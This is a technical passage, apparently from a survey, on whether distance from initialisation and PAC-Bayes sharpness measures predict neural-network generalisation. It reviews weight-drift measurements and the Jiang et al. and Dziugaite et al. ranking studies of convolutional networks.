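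*Train longer, generalize better* explains the slow growth in distance from initialisation as a random walk over a hilly loss surface. If barrier height grows in proportion to the distance $d$ from the start, and the time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, then reaching $d$ takes about $e^d$ steps, so the distance after $t$ steps is about $\log t$. The paper reports moving an untrained ResNet-44 in 1,000 random directions and finding that the typical change in loss grew linearly with distance, as the model requires. However, training does not follow random directions, so this is only indirect evidence about its path.

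Hoffer and colleagues also mention a rival explanation that does not involve randomness. In logistic regression on linearly separable data, the weights grow as $\log t$ in the direction with the largest margin, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. In one dimension, $dw/dt = e^{-w}$, so $w \approx \log t$. This explanation fits the late stage of training better than the early stage, which Hoffer and colleagues measured, because it assumes that the model can already classify every training example correctly.

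*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) gives some evidence against the idea that weights follow a pure random walk. It compares the length of each weight's path with its final displacement. In a random walk, some weights would travel a long way and end near where they began. In a typical training run, no weights did this, and displacement was proportional to path length.

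Batch size affects $D$ in two ways. Hoffer and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs, so smaller batches meant more updates. For 100 epochs on 50,000 images, batches of 128 give about 39,000 updates and batches of 4,096 give about 1,200. If $D$ were exactly proportional to $\log t$, the extra updates alone would make $D$ about 1.5 times as large for the smaller batches. The rate of growth also varied with batch size and was highest at 128.

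The learning rate $\eta$ can offset the second effect. The random part of an update has a variance proportional to $\eta^2/M$, where $M$ is the batch size, so scaling $\eta$ with $\sqrt M$ keeps the noise constant. Hoffer and colleagues found that the average step was typically orders of magnitude smaller than this random part, and that the scaling, together with a change to batch normalisation, brought the growth curves closer together.

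These changes also affected accuracy. The ResNet-44 reached 92.8% on held-out CIFAR-10 images with batches of 128 and 86.1% with batches of 4,096. Adjusting the learning rate and the normalisation raised the large-batch accuracy to 90.5%, and training for as many updates as the small-batch run raised it to 93.1%. Hoffer and colleagues suggest that weights may have to move far from $w_0$ to reach wide, flat minima. If so, a larger $D$ can accompany a smaller generalisation gap.

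### Changes of length and direction

The same $D$ can come from very different movements. Let $\ell_0 = \|w_0\|$ and $\ell = \|w\|$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the two vectors. Then

$$D^2 = (\ell - \ell_0)^2 + 2\,\ell\,\ell_0\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

The first term comes from the change of length. The second comes from the change of direction and contains the cosine distance, $1-\cos\theta$. For a starting length of 24:

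| Final length | Angle | Cosine distance | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10° | 0.015 | 4.2 |
| 48 | 0° | 0 | 24 |
| 24 | 60° | 0.5 | 24 |
| 24 | 90° | 1 | 33.9 |

In the second row, every weight has doubled, which does not change the classes that a ReLU network without biases predicts. In the third row, $D$ is the same, but the network may compute an entirely different function.

In *Layer rotation*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2018) isolated the effect of direction by building an optimiser that returns each layer's weights to their starting length after every update and controls how far they turn. They used it to train convolutional networks on five image-classification tasks. All settings reached about 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy differed by up to 30 percentage points. Networks whose layers turned further had higher test accuracy, and it was highest when nearly every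 layer reached a cosine distance of 1, at right angles to its starting weights.

With the length fixed, $D$ depends only on the angle between the initial and final weights, and a layer that ends at right angles to its initialisation has $D = \sqrt2\,\|w_0\|$. The networks that generalised best had therefore moved furthest, whereas a complexity measure should be smaller for networks that generalise better. They were also far from the wide-network limit, in which the angle tends to zero.

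Standard training produced similar results. SGD without weight decay rotated the layers by less than a right angle, while SGD with weight decay rotated them by a full right angle and matched the best test accuracies. At a right angle, $w_0$ is a worse centre for the prior than zero. More rotation did not always improve test accuracy, though. At very high learning rates, the layers rotated abruptly without reducing the training loss, and test accuracy fell.

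### Measurements on transformers

In recent language models, weights keep moving long after the outputs have largely settled. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of models with public training checkpoints. They measured distance from the weights at step 120,000, not from $w_0$. Over the next 10,000 steps, the squared distance grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, as in an ordinary random walk, with growth exponents between 0.83 and 1.1 for models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

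The KL divergence between the models' output distributions grew much more slowly, with exponents of 0.15 to 0.33. Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model for ten times as many steps multiplied the squared weight distance by about 8 and the output divergence by about 1.6. Kishino and colleagues attribute the difference to the many weight settings that produce the same outputs.

The weights of convolutional networks also keep moving after performance has converged. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) resumed training pretrained networks and found that squared displacement from the pretrained weights followed a power law in the number of steps. Squared displacement grew logarithmically when training started from an untrained network.

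Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed OpenCoder-1.5B over two trillion tokens at a constant learning rate of 0.0003, and compared how far three weight matrices in one layer moved between checkpoints with a free random walk whose steps equal the learning rate. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the matrices moved 0.65 times as far as the free walk early in training and 0.30 times as far late in training. Over 25,000 steps, that is about 0.031 per weight early and 0.014 late. Successive updates increasingly cancelled out, but the matrices kept moving, while the loss at positions where Python's grammar largely determines the next token was mostly flat after the first 4% of training.

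The lengths of these matrices grew by 81% to 89%. Training could have caused this growth without mainly scaling up the weights. In a space with millions of dimensions, random movement is almost always at right angles to the starting vector, so moving a distance $D$ increases the length from $\ell_0$ to $\ell$, where $\ell^2 \approx \ell_0^2 + D^2$. This would produce the observed growth if $D$ were about 1.5 to 1.6 times the starting length.

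The same caution applies to *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020), which reports that the parameter norm of T5-base (220 million parameters) grew as $\sqrt t$. Successive checkpoints also pointed in increasingly similar directions, which the paper interprets as evidence that the direction converges. But a random walk would produce both results. Its positions after $t$ and $t+k$ steps have a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{t/(t+k)}$, which approaches 1 as $t$ grows for fixed $k$. A better test would compare steps $t$ and $2t$, where the similarity would stay near 0.71 for a random walk but approach 1 if the direction converged.

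Weight length can shrink later in training. According to *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026), the typical size of the attention-output weights in the smallest Pythia model peaked near step 10,000, then fell by 46% as the learning rate decayed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it was still rising at the end of training. Comparing models of different sizes after the same number of steps therefore also means comparing different stages of training.

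*Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (2026) separates two sources of growth in weight size: the predictability of the training data, whose influence levels off during training, and a floor that keeps accumulating. If $D$ behaves similarly, it becomes less informative about the data over long training runs.

### Separating what was learned from how training ran

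Two training runs from the same $w_0$, on the same examples in different random orders, give an estimate of how much of $D$ comes from the order. If the runs end a distance $B$ apart, the order accounts for about $B^2/2$ of $D^2$. This is because each run's movement is the average movement over all orders plus a deviation specific to its own order. The two deviations are independent with mean zero, so $B^2$ is on average twice the mean squared length of one deviation. With $D = 20$ and $B = 18$, the order accounts for 162 of 400, or about 40%.

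In the MNIST experiments with one image per update, Nagarajan and Kolter found that $B$ grew as fast as $D$ when they added training examples, so the order-specific share of the distance did not shrink. They also trained pairs of networks from the same $w_0$ on different samples of images. Every network on the straight line between the two networks in a pair had the same test error as those two.

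Comparing changes in $D$ with changes in test error also helps to separate the causes:

| Change | $D$ | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| More wrong labels | rises | rises |
| Wider network | flat or falls | flat or falls |
| More training examples | rises | falls |
| Smaller batches, same stopping rule | rises | falls slightly |
| More updates at a high learning rate | rises | falls |
| More rotation at fixed length | rises | usually falls |

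$D$ most clearly reflects what a network learned when training labels are wrong. If the architecture, the number of examples and the stopping rule are held fixed, the extra movement comes from memorising labels that follow no pattern. Width affects $D$ mostly through the number of units that contribute to the output and the size of their initial weights. Differences in $D$ caused by batch size, learning rate, weight decay or the number of updates mainly reflect how training was run, even when these settings also affect test error.

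A larger training set can move the weights further for two reasons. New examples can contain new information, and the network then has to change its function to fit them. At a fixed batch size and number of epochs, more examples also mean more updates and more accumulated noise. Repeating the two-order experiment at each sample size would show how much of the growth in distance comes from each cause.

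## Do the measures rank convolutional networks correctly?

Two large studies, by Jiang and colleagues (2019) and Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), tested whether networks with higher values of these measures have larger generalisation gaps. Both groups trained small convolutional networks on images. Dziugaite and colleagues also criticised how the first study scored the measures.

### The 2019 experiment

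Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings and gave each of them three values:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout (share of units switched off at random during training) | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Learning rate | three per optimiser; 0.01, 0.032 and 0.1 for SGD |
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers |
| Optimiser | momentum SGD, Adam, RMSProp |
| Weight decay | three per optimiser, including zero |
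| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels |

The combinations make $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks. Each was trained on CIFAR-10 to a target cross-entropy of 0.01, which fewer than 5% failed to reach. Five repeats of the experiment and one run on SVHN brought the total above 10,000.

### Kendall's τ and the average Ψ

To score a measure, take two of the networks and check whether the one with the higher value also has the larger gap. Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, does this for every pair:

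$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for an exactly reversed one and about 0 for a random one. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$.

A measure can get a respectable $\tau$ for a trivial reason. Here are four invented networks:

| Depth | Learning rate | Gap | Measure |
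|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | low | 0.20 | 8 |
| 2 | high | 0.18 | 9 |
| 4 | low | 0.12 | 4 |
| 4 | high | 0.10 | 5 |

The measure ranks four of the six pairs correctly, so $\tau = (4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$. But all four differ in depth, and the measure misranks the two pairs that differ only in learning rate.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed $\tau$ separately for each setting. For learning rate, they took every group of networks that agree in everything except learning rate, computed $\tau$ within each group and averaged the results. This gives a score $\psi_i$ for setting $i$, and the average over the $n$ settings is

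$$\Psi = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \psi_i.$$

In the example, $\psi$ is 1 for depth and −1 for learning rate, so $\Psi = 0$. The real experiment has 729 groups of three networks for each setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure whose ranking was perfect for depth and random for the other settings would have $\tau = 0.362$ on their networks, but $\Psi = 0.11$.

### Scores on CIFAR-10

| Measure | Overall $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
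|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialisation, $D$ | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Distance from zero, $\lVert w\rVert$ | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| $\mu_{\text{init}}$ | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| $1/\sigma^2$ | 0.303 | 0.346 |
| $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ | 0.175 | 0.052 |
| $\mu_{\text{mag-orig}}$ | 0.410 | 0.284 |
| $1/\sigma'^2$ | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| $1/\alpha'^2$ | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

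The last row is a baseline for comparison. Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their actual generalisation gaps after adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

$D$ usually ranks the networks in the wrong order. Its $\Psi$ of −0.341 means that when one setting changed, the network that had moved further from initialisation had the smaller generalisation gap in about two thirds of comparisons. The init-referenced measure is little better than guessing. Training loss gave a better ranking than either, with a $\Psi$ of 0.147, even though every network stopped training at a loss near 0.01 and only small differences remained.

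The best PAC-Bayes measure is $1/\alpha'^2$, the worst-case relative noise. Its $\Psi$ corresponds to ordering about 76% of comparisons correctly, slightly more than the noisy copy of the true gap does, though its overall $\tau$ is much lower than the noisy copy's. So $1/\alpha'^2$ is good at predicting whether a single change will widen or narrow the generalisation gap, but less good at comparing networks that differ in several ways at once.

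Random variation between runs does not explain these differences. Over the five repeats, the standard deviation of $\Psi$ was about 0.005 for most measures.

### Why the starting weights are the worse reference point

The scores for individual settings show where $D$ goes wrong:

| Setting varied | $D$ | $\lVert w\rVert$ | $1/\sigma^2$ | $\mu_{\text{init}}$ | $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
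| Batch size | −0.317 | 0.236 | 0.501 | 0.372 | 0.526 |
| Dropout | −0.833 | −0.516 | −0.033 | −0.457 | −0.076 |
| Learning rate | −0.718 | 0.174 | 0.744 | 0.042 | 0.705 |
| Depth | 0.526 | 0.330 | 0.200 | 0.644 | 0.546 |
| Optimiser | −0.214 | 0.187 | 0.346 | 0.179 | 0.341 |
| Weight decay | −0.669 | 0.124 | 0.609 | −0.179 | 0.564 |
| Width | −0.166 | −0.170 | 0.056 | −0.142 | −0.086 |

$D$ correlates with the generalisation gap with the right sign only when depth varies. Higher learning rates, more dropout and stronger weight decay all tended to reduce the gap in this experiment, but they also moved the weights further from $w_0$.

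The difference between $D$ and $\|w\|$ comes from how much of the initial vector remains after training, since $D^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|w_0\|^2 - 2\,w\cdot w_0$. Networks that differ only in learning rate have nearly the same initial length $\|w_0\|$. If a higher learning rate leaves $\|w\|$ the same or smaller but makes $D$ larger, the overlap $w\cdot w_0$ must have fallen.

Suppose two networks start with weight vectors of length 24. The one trained with the low learning rate ends with length 30, at a distance of 15 from its start. The other ends with length 28, at a distance of 30. In the first network, the component of $w$ along $w_0$ is slightly longer than $w_0$, while in the second it is only 40% as long. $D$ is twice as large in the second network mainly because training erased much of the random initialisation, which has nothing to do with how closely the network fits its particular training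 images.

This also explains the low score of $\mu_{\text{init}}$, which ranks networks by $D/\sigma$. The tolerated noise $\sigma$ alone scores 0.744 for learning rate. But a higher learning rate raises both $\sigma$ and $D$, and the two effects nearly cancel, so $\mu_{\text{init}}$ scores 0.042. When $\|w\|$ replaces $D$, it offsets little of the rise in $\sigma$, and the score stays at 0.705.

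$D$ was negatively correlated with the gap even when Jiang and colleagues looked only at networks trained without weight decay. Weight decay may add to the problem, because it pulls weights towards zero and away from $w_0$, but learning rate and dropout have even more negative scores, and their effects don't depend on weight decay.

Nagarajan and Kolter found that $D$ stays flat or falls as fully connected networks get wider, but in these convolutional networks it probably rose with width in nearly every case. Its score for width, −0.166, is almost the same as the −0.171 of a plain parameter count, which always rises with width. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.1 instead, the two scores were identical. The difference from the fully connected networks may be due to batch normalisation, which the convolutional networks used and which was folded into the convolutions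 before measurement.

$\|w\|$ also adds little. Replacing $1/\sigma^2$ with $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ raises $\Psi$ only from 0.346 to 0.360, so nearly all of the measure's success comes from the tolerated noise. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some of the norm's information is lost when a fixed formula combines it with sharpness into one number. The origin again did better than initialisation as the reference point when *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024) repeated the protocol on another architecture, with $\Psi$ at 0.245 for $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ and −0.009 for $\mu_{\text{init}}$.

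### The magnitude-aware measures

| Setting varied | $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ | $\mu_{\text{mag-orig}}$ | $1/\sigma'^2$ | $1/\alpha'^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.425 | 0.532 | 0.490 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | −0.658 | −0.480 | −0.215 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | −0.035 | 0.508 | 0.505 | 0.762 |
| Depth | 0.874 | 0.902 | 0.896 | 0.824 |
| Optimiser | 0.099 | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | −0.407 | 0.155 | 0.147 | 0.741 |
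| Width | 0.069 | 0.186 | 0.195 | 0.269 |

$\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ has a small positive $\Psi$ only because it scores 0.874 on depth. Its scores on the other six hyperparameters average −0.08. Its overall $\tau$ of 0.175 is less than half of what a perfect ranking by depth alone would give.

Only $1/\alpha'^2$ has a positive score for all seven settings. It differs most clearly from the other measures on dropout. Networks trained with more dropout had smaller generalisation gaps but tolerated slightly less random relative noise, and they appeared more robust only in the worst-case search.

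The values for $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ and $\mu_{\text{mag-orig}}$ are less certain than the rest. The five-run averages reverse the depth scores of both measures and put their $\Psi$ at −0.134 and −0.126, which would make them worse than guessing. This doubt does not affect $1/\sigma'^2$ and $1/\alpha'^2$, whose five-run averages are 0.316 and 0.512.

The noise level alone ranks the networks well when the noise is scaled to each weight, but the evidence for the full magnitude-aware bound is weak. Even in the best case, adding the KL divergence lowers $\Psi$ from 0.315 to 0.284.

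### A second dataset and an earlier stopping point

On SVHN, $D$ had a positive $\tau$ of 0.177 but a $\Psi$ of −0.220. Depth affects the gap much more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10: ranking networks by depth alone gives a $\tau$ of 0.62 on SVHN and 0.36 on CIFAR-10. $D$ scored 0.887 for depth but was negative for each of the other six settings, so a reader who looked only at $\tau$ would wrongly conclude that distance works on SVHN. The other results were similar to those on CIFAR-10, with a $\Psi$ of 0.050 for $\mu_{\text{init}}$, 0.319 for $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ and 0.517 for $1/\alpha'^2$.

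The advantage of $1/\alpha'^2$ depends on when training stops. For CIFAR-10 networks stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.1, its $\Psi$ was 0.256, only slightly above the 0.243 for $\mu_{\text{orig}}$. The $\Psi$ of $D$ was still negative, at −0.269.

### The conditional-independence test

Even $\Psi$ measures only correlation, so it can't establish whether a higher learning rate reduces the generalisation gap by making the network more tolerant of noise, or affects the gap and the noise tolerance separately. Jiang and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart with a test based on Verma and Pearl's Inductive Causation algorithm, which infers causal links from patterns of statistical independence.

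For a random pair of networks, let $V_\mu$ record which has the higher measure and $V_g$ which has the larger gap. Their mutual information is the amount that knowing $V_\mu$ reduces the uncertainty about $V_g$. The test computes it after fixing a set $S$ of settings for both networks, divides by the uncertainty in $V_g$ so that the result lies between 0 and 1, and takes the lowest value over all sets of up to two settings:

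$$\mathcal K(\mu) = \min_{|S|\le 2}\;\frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid S)}{H(V_g \mid S)}.$$

If a measure is informative only because it reflects depth, $\mathcal K$ falls to about zero once $S$ contains depth. $\mathcal K$ is exactly zero for the parameter count, which depends only on depth and width.

| Measure | $\mathcal K$ |
|---|---|
| $1/\alpha'^2$ | 0.0544 |
| $1/\sigma'^2$ | 0.0241 |
| $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ | 0.0225 |
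| $\mu_{\text{mag-orig}}$ | 0.0221 |
| $D$ | 0.0128 |
| $\mu_{\text{init}}$ | 0.0030 |
| $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ | 0.0004 |

For comparison, the true gap with noise of 5 percentage points scores 0.0503. $\mu_{\text{mag-init}}$ is about as informative as random numbers.

Mutual information ignores the direction of a correlation, so $D$ scores higher than $\mu_{\text{init}}$ even though $D$ ranks networks backwards. When no settings are fixed, the score depends only on the size of $\tau$ and equals $1 - h\big(\tfrac{1+\tau}{2}\big)$, where $h(p)$ is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. For $D$, a $\tau$ of −0.263 gives 0.050, the reported value. Jiang and colleagues say that $1/\alpha'^2$ had the highest mutual information overall, but their appendix gives 0.0559 for a measure that uses the product of the layers' spectral norms and has a $\tau$ of −0.576. A high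 $\mathcal K$ therefore supports a theory only if the correlation has the sign that the theory predicts.

In late 2020, members of both research teams ran a contest to find better measures. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules. The contest ranked entries by conditional mutual information and offered $\Psi$ only as a substitute that took less computation. Jiang, Foret and colleagues call the mutual information "the more principled measurement" but report that the two agreed closely in most cases they tested.

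### Scoring by the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues object to the averaging in $\Psi$. They argue that a theory explaining generalisation should predict the effect of every change within its scope, and that a good average can hide changes for which the prediction is always wrong.

The experiment varied learning rate, depth (2 to 6 blocks), width (200 to 400 channels), training-set size (6,250 to 50,000 images) and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). Each of the 1,000 combinations ran with ten random seeds. All the networks used SGD with momentum, and none used dropout or weight decay. In the 2019 study, by contrast, about two thirds of the networks used dropout and about two thirds used weight decay.

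They call two combinations that differ in one setting an *environment*. An example is a change from 2 to 3 blocks at one particular width, learning rate, training-set size and dataset. Ten seeds on each side give 100 pairs of networks. The sign error in environment $e$ is the share of those pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order, and the robust sign error is the largest over all environments:

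$$\text{robust sign error} = \max_{e}\;\Pr(\text{wrong order in } e).$$

If each comparison counts in both directions, there are 16,000 environments, which gives the 1.6 million pairs the paper reports for each of 24 measures.

Some generalisation gaps differ too little to rank reliably on a test set of 10,000 images. Dziugaite and colleagues gave less weight to pairs with similar gaps, and none to pairs whose gaps differed by less than about 2 percentage points. They then dropped environments with too few usable pairs. For width, only 328 of 4,000 environments remained. The widest networks were only twice as wide as the narrowest, and all of them had far more parameters than necessary, so the gap hardly changed.

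### No measure passed, but some failures were narrow

All 24 measures had a robust sign error of 1, meaning that each ordered every counted pair wrongly in at least one environment. Flipping a coin would give a sign error of about 0.5 in every environment, so by this standard no measure did better than chance.

The results for particular kinds of change are more informative:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures predicted correctly that more data reduces the gap. The study divides every measure by $\sqrt m$, which makes this easier, but it does not guarantee success. Some measures based on the product of layer norms grew faster than $\sqrt m$ in shallow, narrow networks.
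- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most environments. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better in some.
- **Width.** Every measure had a robust sign error close to 1, although some PAC-Bayes measures were reliable in a large share of the environments that survived the noise filter.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

Among the magnitude-aware measures, Dziugaite and colleagues examine $1/\sigma'^2$ most closely. It was good at predicting the effect of going from 3 to 4 blocks, had mixed results from 3 to 6, and failed completely from 4 to 5. Nearly all its depth failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily. It was, however, one of the few measures with a fairly good average for changes in width on CIFAR-10.

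On SVHN, $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ had a sign error above 1% in only ten depth environments, all involving the widest networks, the lowest learning rates and the smallest training set. It also exceeded 1% in 16 width environments, all with the shallowest networks, high learning rates and fewer than 50,000 images. Someone using $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ on similar SVHN networks would therefore know which combinations to avoid.

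In a separate experiment, Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether the measures can predict the size of the gap. For each measure, they fitted one straight line to all 1,000 combinations, chosen to minimise the worst error. Many measures beat a constant guess, and the PAC-Bayes measures based on tolerated noise were among the best.

The 24 measures in the stricter test did not include $1/\alpha'^2$, which performed best in 2019, or any other worst-case sharpness measure. The result that no measure is robust therefore does not cover these measures.

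### Average or worst case?

Suppose measure A orders every pair of networks correctly in nine of ten environments and every pair wrongly in the tenth, while measure B orders 40% of the pairs wrongly in each of the ten.

| | Average sign error | Robust sign error |
|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Measure B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B does better in the worst case, but it is not much better than a coin flip and would be of little use. Although A does better on average, the average does not show that it fails completely under one particular change. Dziugaite and colleagues also report the 90th percentile of the sign error, which shows whether failures are common or rare. Their most useful findings come from looking at where the failures occur.

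In the published reviews of the paper by Dziugaite and colleagues, one reviewer was not convinced that the worst case is the better quantity and thought the "weakest link" argument had only a poetic justification. Another pointed out that the result depends on which values the experimenters include, so a study with only two widths might give a different result. This is a real weakness, because adding environments can only raise a maximum and so can never make a measure look better. Averages also depend on the choice of values, but a single odd combination affects them much less.

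According to one of the same reviewers, the best measure on average in the submitted version was the number of parameters, even though it uses no information about the trained weights. Like all the other measures, it had $\sqrt m$ in its denominator, so it always predicted a smaller gap for a larger training set.

The two studies also disagree about depth. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that was much better than a coin flip on average when depth changed, while several measures in the 2019 study scored above 0.8. Both results are averages, so the scoring method cannot be the main reason for the disagreement. The studies used networks with different dropout, weight decay, optimisers and ranges of depth, and the 2019 study did not filter out noisy comparisons. A measure's score therefore depends on the population of networks tested. Zhang and Louis conclude from the two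 studies that no single measure explains generalisation under all the changes tested, and this conclusion does not depend on the choice of score.

### What the studies can show about causes

Comparing networks that differ in only one of the seven settings removes the influence of the other six, but the setting that varies still affects both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues recorded how well simple rules, such as "a higher learning rate means a smaller gap", predict the gap. The rules score 0.733 for learning rate, 0.969 for dropout, 0.909 for depth, 0.735 for weight decay, 0.652 for batch size, 0.171 for width and −0.055 for optimiser. A single number that added up these seven rules would have a $\Psi$ of about 0.59, higher than any measure in the study, and could be computed from the settings alone.

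Tolerated noise scores 0.744 for learning rate, almost the same as the rule of thumb. Flatness could be reducing the generalisation gap, but learning rate could also be affecting flatness and the gap separately.

The conditional-independence test goes further but doesn't settle this. It assumes that settings influence the gap only through some complexity measure, and it fixes at most two settings at a time. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the remaining five can still create a correlation that is not causal. Fixing all seven doesn't help, because every measure then scores zero in this setup. One of their reviewers replied that zero is the correct score, because once every setting is known, only training randomness is left, and repeated runs perform about equally well. That may be true, but the test still can't identify a cause if every measure scores zero.

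Taking the minimum over sets of settings differs in one important way from taking the worst case over environments, although the reviewer also thought the two were close. For each set, the test averages over all the values of the fixed settings, so the average can hide a failure at one particular depth and learning rate. The robust sign error keeps such failures separate.

Dziugaite and colleagues do not claim that their method finds causes. A measure that determined the generalisation gap would predict the effect of every possible change to the settings, so a complete failure to predict counts against the measure as a full causal explanation. Successful prediction is weaker evidence for a causal explanation, because some other quantity might change along with the measure in every environment tested.

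They illustrate this with a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin. A valid bound on its error grows with the length of the weight vector. This length reflects how hard the data were to separate, and it can predict the error well across many datasets. But doubling the weights after training doubles the length without changing any prediction, so the error stays the same.

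The same experiment can be done with $D$ in a ReLU network without biases, where doubling all the weights changes $D$ but not the predicted classes. Distance from initialisation therefore cannot be a direct cause of the generalisation gap, even if the two are correlated in a given set of networks. This argument does not apply to $\sigma'$ and $\alpha'$, because such rescaling does not affect relative noise, apart from the small floor $\epsilon$. Testing them would require changing a network's noise tolerance while keeping the training settings fixed, and neither study did this.

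## Other architectures, optimisers and datasets

The 2019 and 2020 rankings come from small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Zhang and Louis computed many of the same measures for two much deeper convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and for fully connected networks, which treat an image as a plain list of pixels. They made small changes to training that barely affect test error, and they call a measure "fragile" if such changes alter its value or trend a lot.

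### Learning curves

Because the bound divides by $m$, Zhang and Louis plot learning curves of $D/\sqrt m$ instead of $D$, as the training set grows from 100 to about 50,000 images. For DenseNet-121 on FashionMNIST with a learning rate of 0.01, $D/\sqrt m$ fell almost in a straight line on logarithmic axes under SGD with momentum. Under Adam it fell and then rose again, although test accuracy was similar. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with Adam, it declined smoothly at a learning rate of 0.01, but at 0.001 it reached a plateau and then dropped late.

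For DenseNet-121 trained with Adam, $D/\sqrt m$ rises, so $D$ grows faster than $\sqrt m$. Nagarajan and Kolter found slower growth in their width experiments.

The curves of the PAC-Bayes measures also changed shape with the optimiser. For ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, they were nearly straight under SGD and had kinks under Adam. Raising Adam's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 swapped the order of $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ and the magnitude-aware measure near the end of the curves. The swap affects which of the two bounds is tighter, but it matters less than the change of shape because ranking networks by either measure doesn't require comparing the two measures.

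### Drift after interpolation

With a learning rate of 0.01, ResNet-50 fitted every FashionMNIST training image after about 27 epochs of SGD or 114 epochs of Adam. After that point, $\mu_{\text{init}}$, $\mu_{\text{orig}}$, $D$ and $\|w\|$ kept rising under Adam but not under SGD, while test error hardly changed.

Zhang and Louis suggest that the cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the output scores after interpolation and that Adam amplifies this. The update rules make this plausible. SGD moves each weight by the learning rate times the gradient, so its steps shrink as the gradients do. Adam also divides the step by a running average of the gradient's recent size. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a steady gradient of 0.000001, SGD moves a weight by 0.00000001 per step, while Adam moves it by about 0.01.

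However, growing output scores can't fully explain the rise in $\mu_{\text{orig}}$. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor leaves $\|w\|/\sigma$ about the same, so the weights must also have moved in ways that did not proportionally increase the network's tolerance to noise. The margins also fit the explanation poorly, because larger scores should keep increasing the margin, but the inverse margin fell early in training and then stayed near a floor under both optimisers.

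### Easy and hard datasets

Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with identical settings. The test-error curves were clearly separate, with MNIST's falling fastest and CIFAR-10's slowest. But $\mu_{\text{orig}}$ was nearly the same for all three datasets at every training-set size, under both Adam and SGD.

Part of the reason may be that the plotted quantity, $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{orig}}/m}$, includes a division by $m$. If $\|w\|/\sigma$ changes little as the training set grows, the curve falls roughly as $1/\sqrt m$ regardless of what is in the images.

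The effect of random labels depended on the optimiser and learning rate. With 10,000 training examples and Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{orig}}/m}$ rose steadily from about 3.6 to 4.7 as the share of corrupted labels increased. At a learning rate of 0.001, it stayed around 8, falling slightly and then rising again. With SGD at 0.01, it stayed between 12 and 13. Corrupting the labels raised the measure by about 30% in the most favourable case, while switching from Adam to SGD roughly tripled it. $\mu_{\text{init}}$ rose strongly with corruption under Adam and mildly under SGD, which agrees with the earlier finding that memorising wrong labels moves the weights further. On this task, distance from initialisation is more informative than distance from zero.

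Another experiment scrambled the pixels of 10,000 MNIST training images. Applying the same permutation to every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, because its architecture ignores which pixels are adjacent. Applying a different random permutation to each image destroys the signal, and test error rises to nearly 50%, the error rate of guessing in this two-class version of the task.

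| Network and optimiser | Test error, original | Test error, scrambled | $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{orig}}/m}$, original | $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{orig}}/m}$, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD | 3.3% | 49.7% | 1.53 | 2.23 |
| Fully connected, Adam | 3.4% | 49.2% | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| ResNet-50, SGD | 2.2% | 46.0% | 15.40 | 13.77 |
| ResNet-50, Adam | 1.6% | 43.7% | 4.50 | 4.16 |

The measure rose by almost half for the fully connected networks, as it should. It fell for ResNet-50, so a network that had learned almost nothing useful scored better than one with an error of 2%. The single shared permutation, which makes the task harder for a convolutional network, also lowered ResNet-50's measure under SGD, from 15.40 to 13.53, while raising its test error from 2.2% to 6.0%.

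### A schedule that inflates the weights

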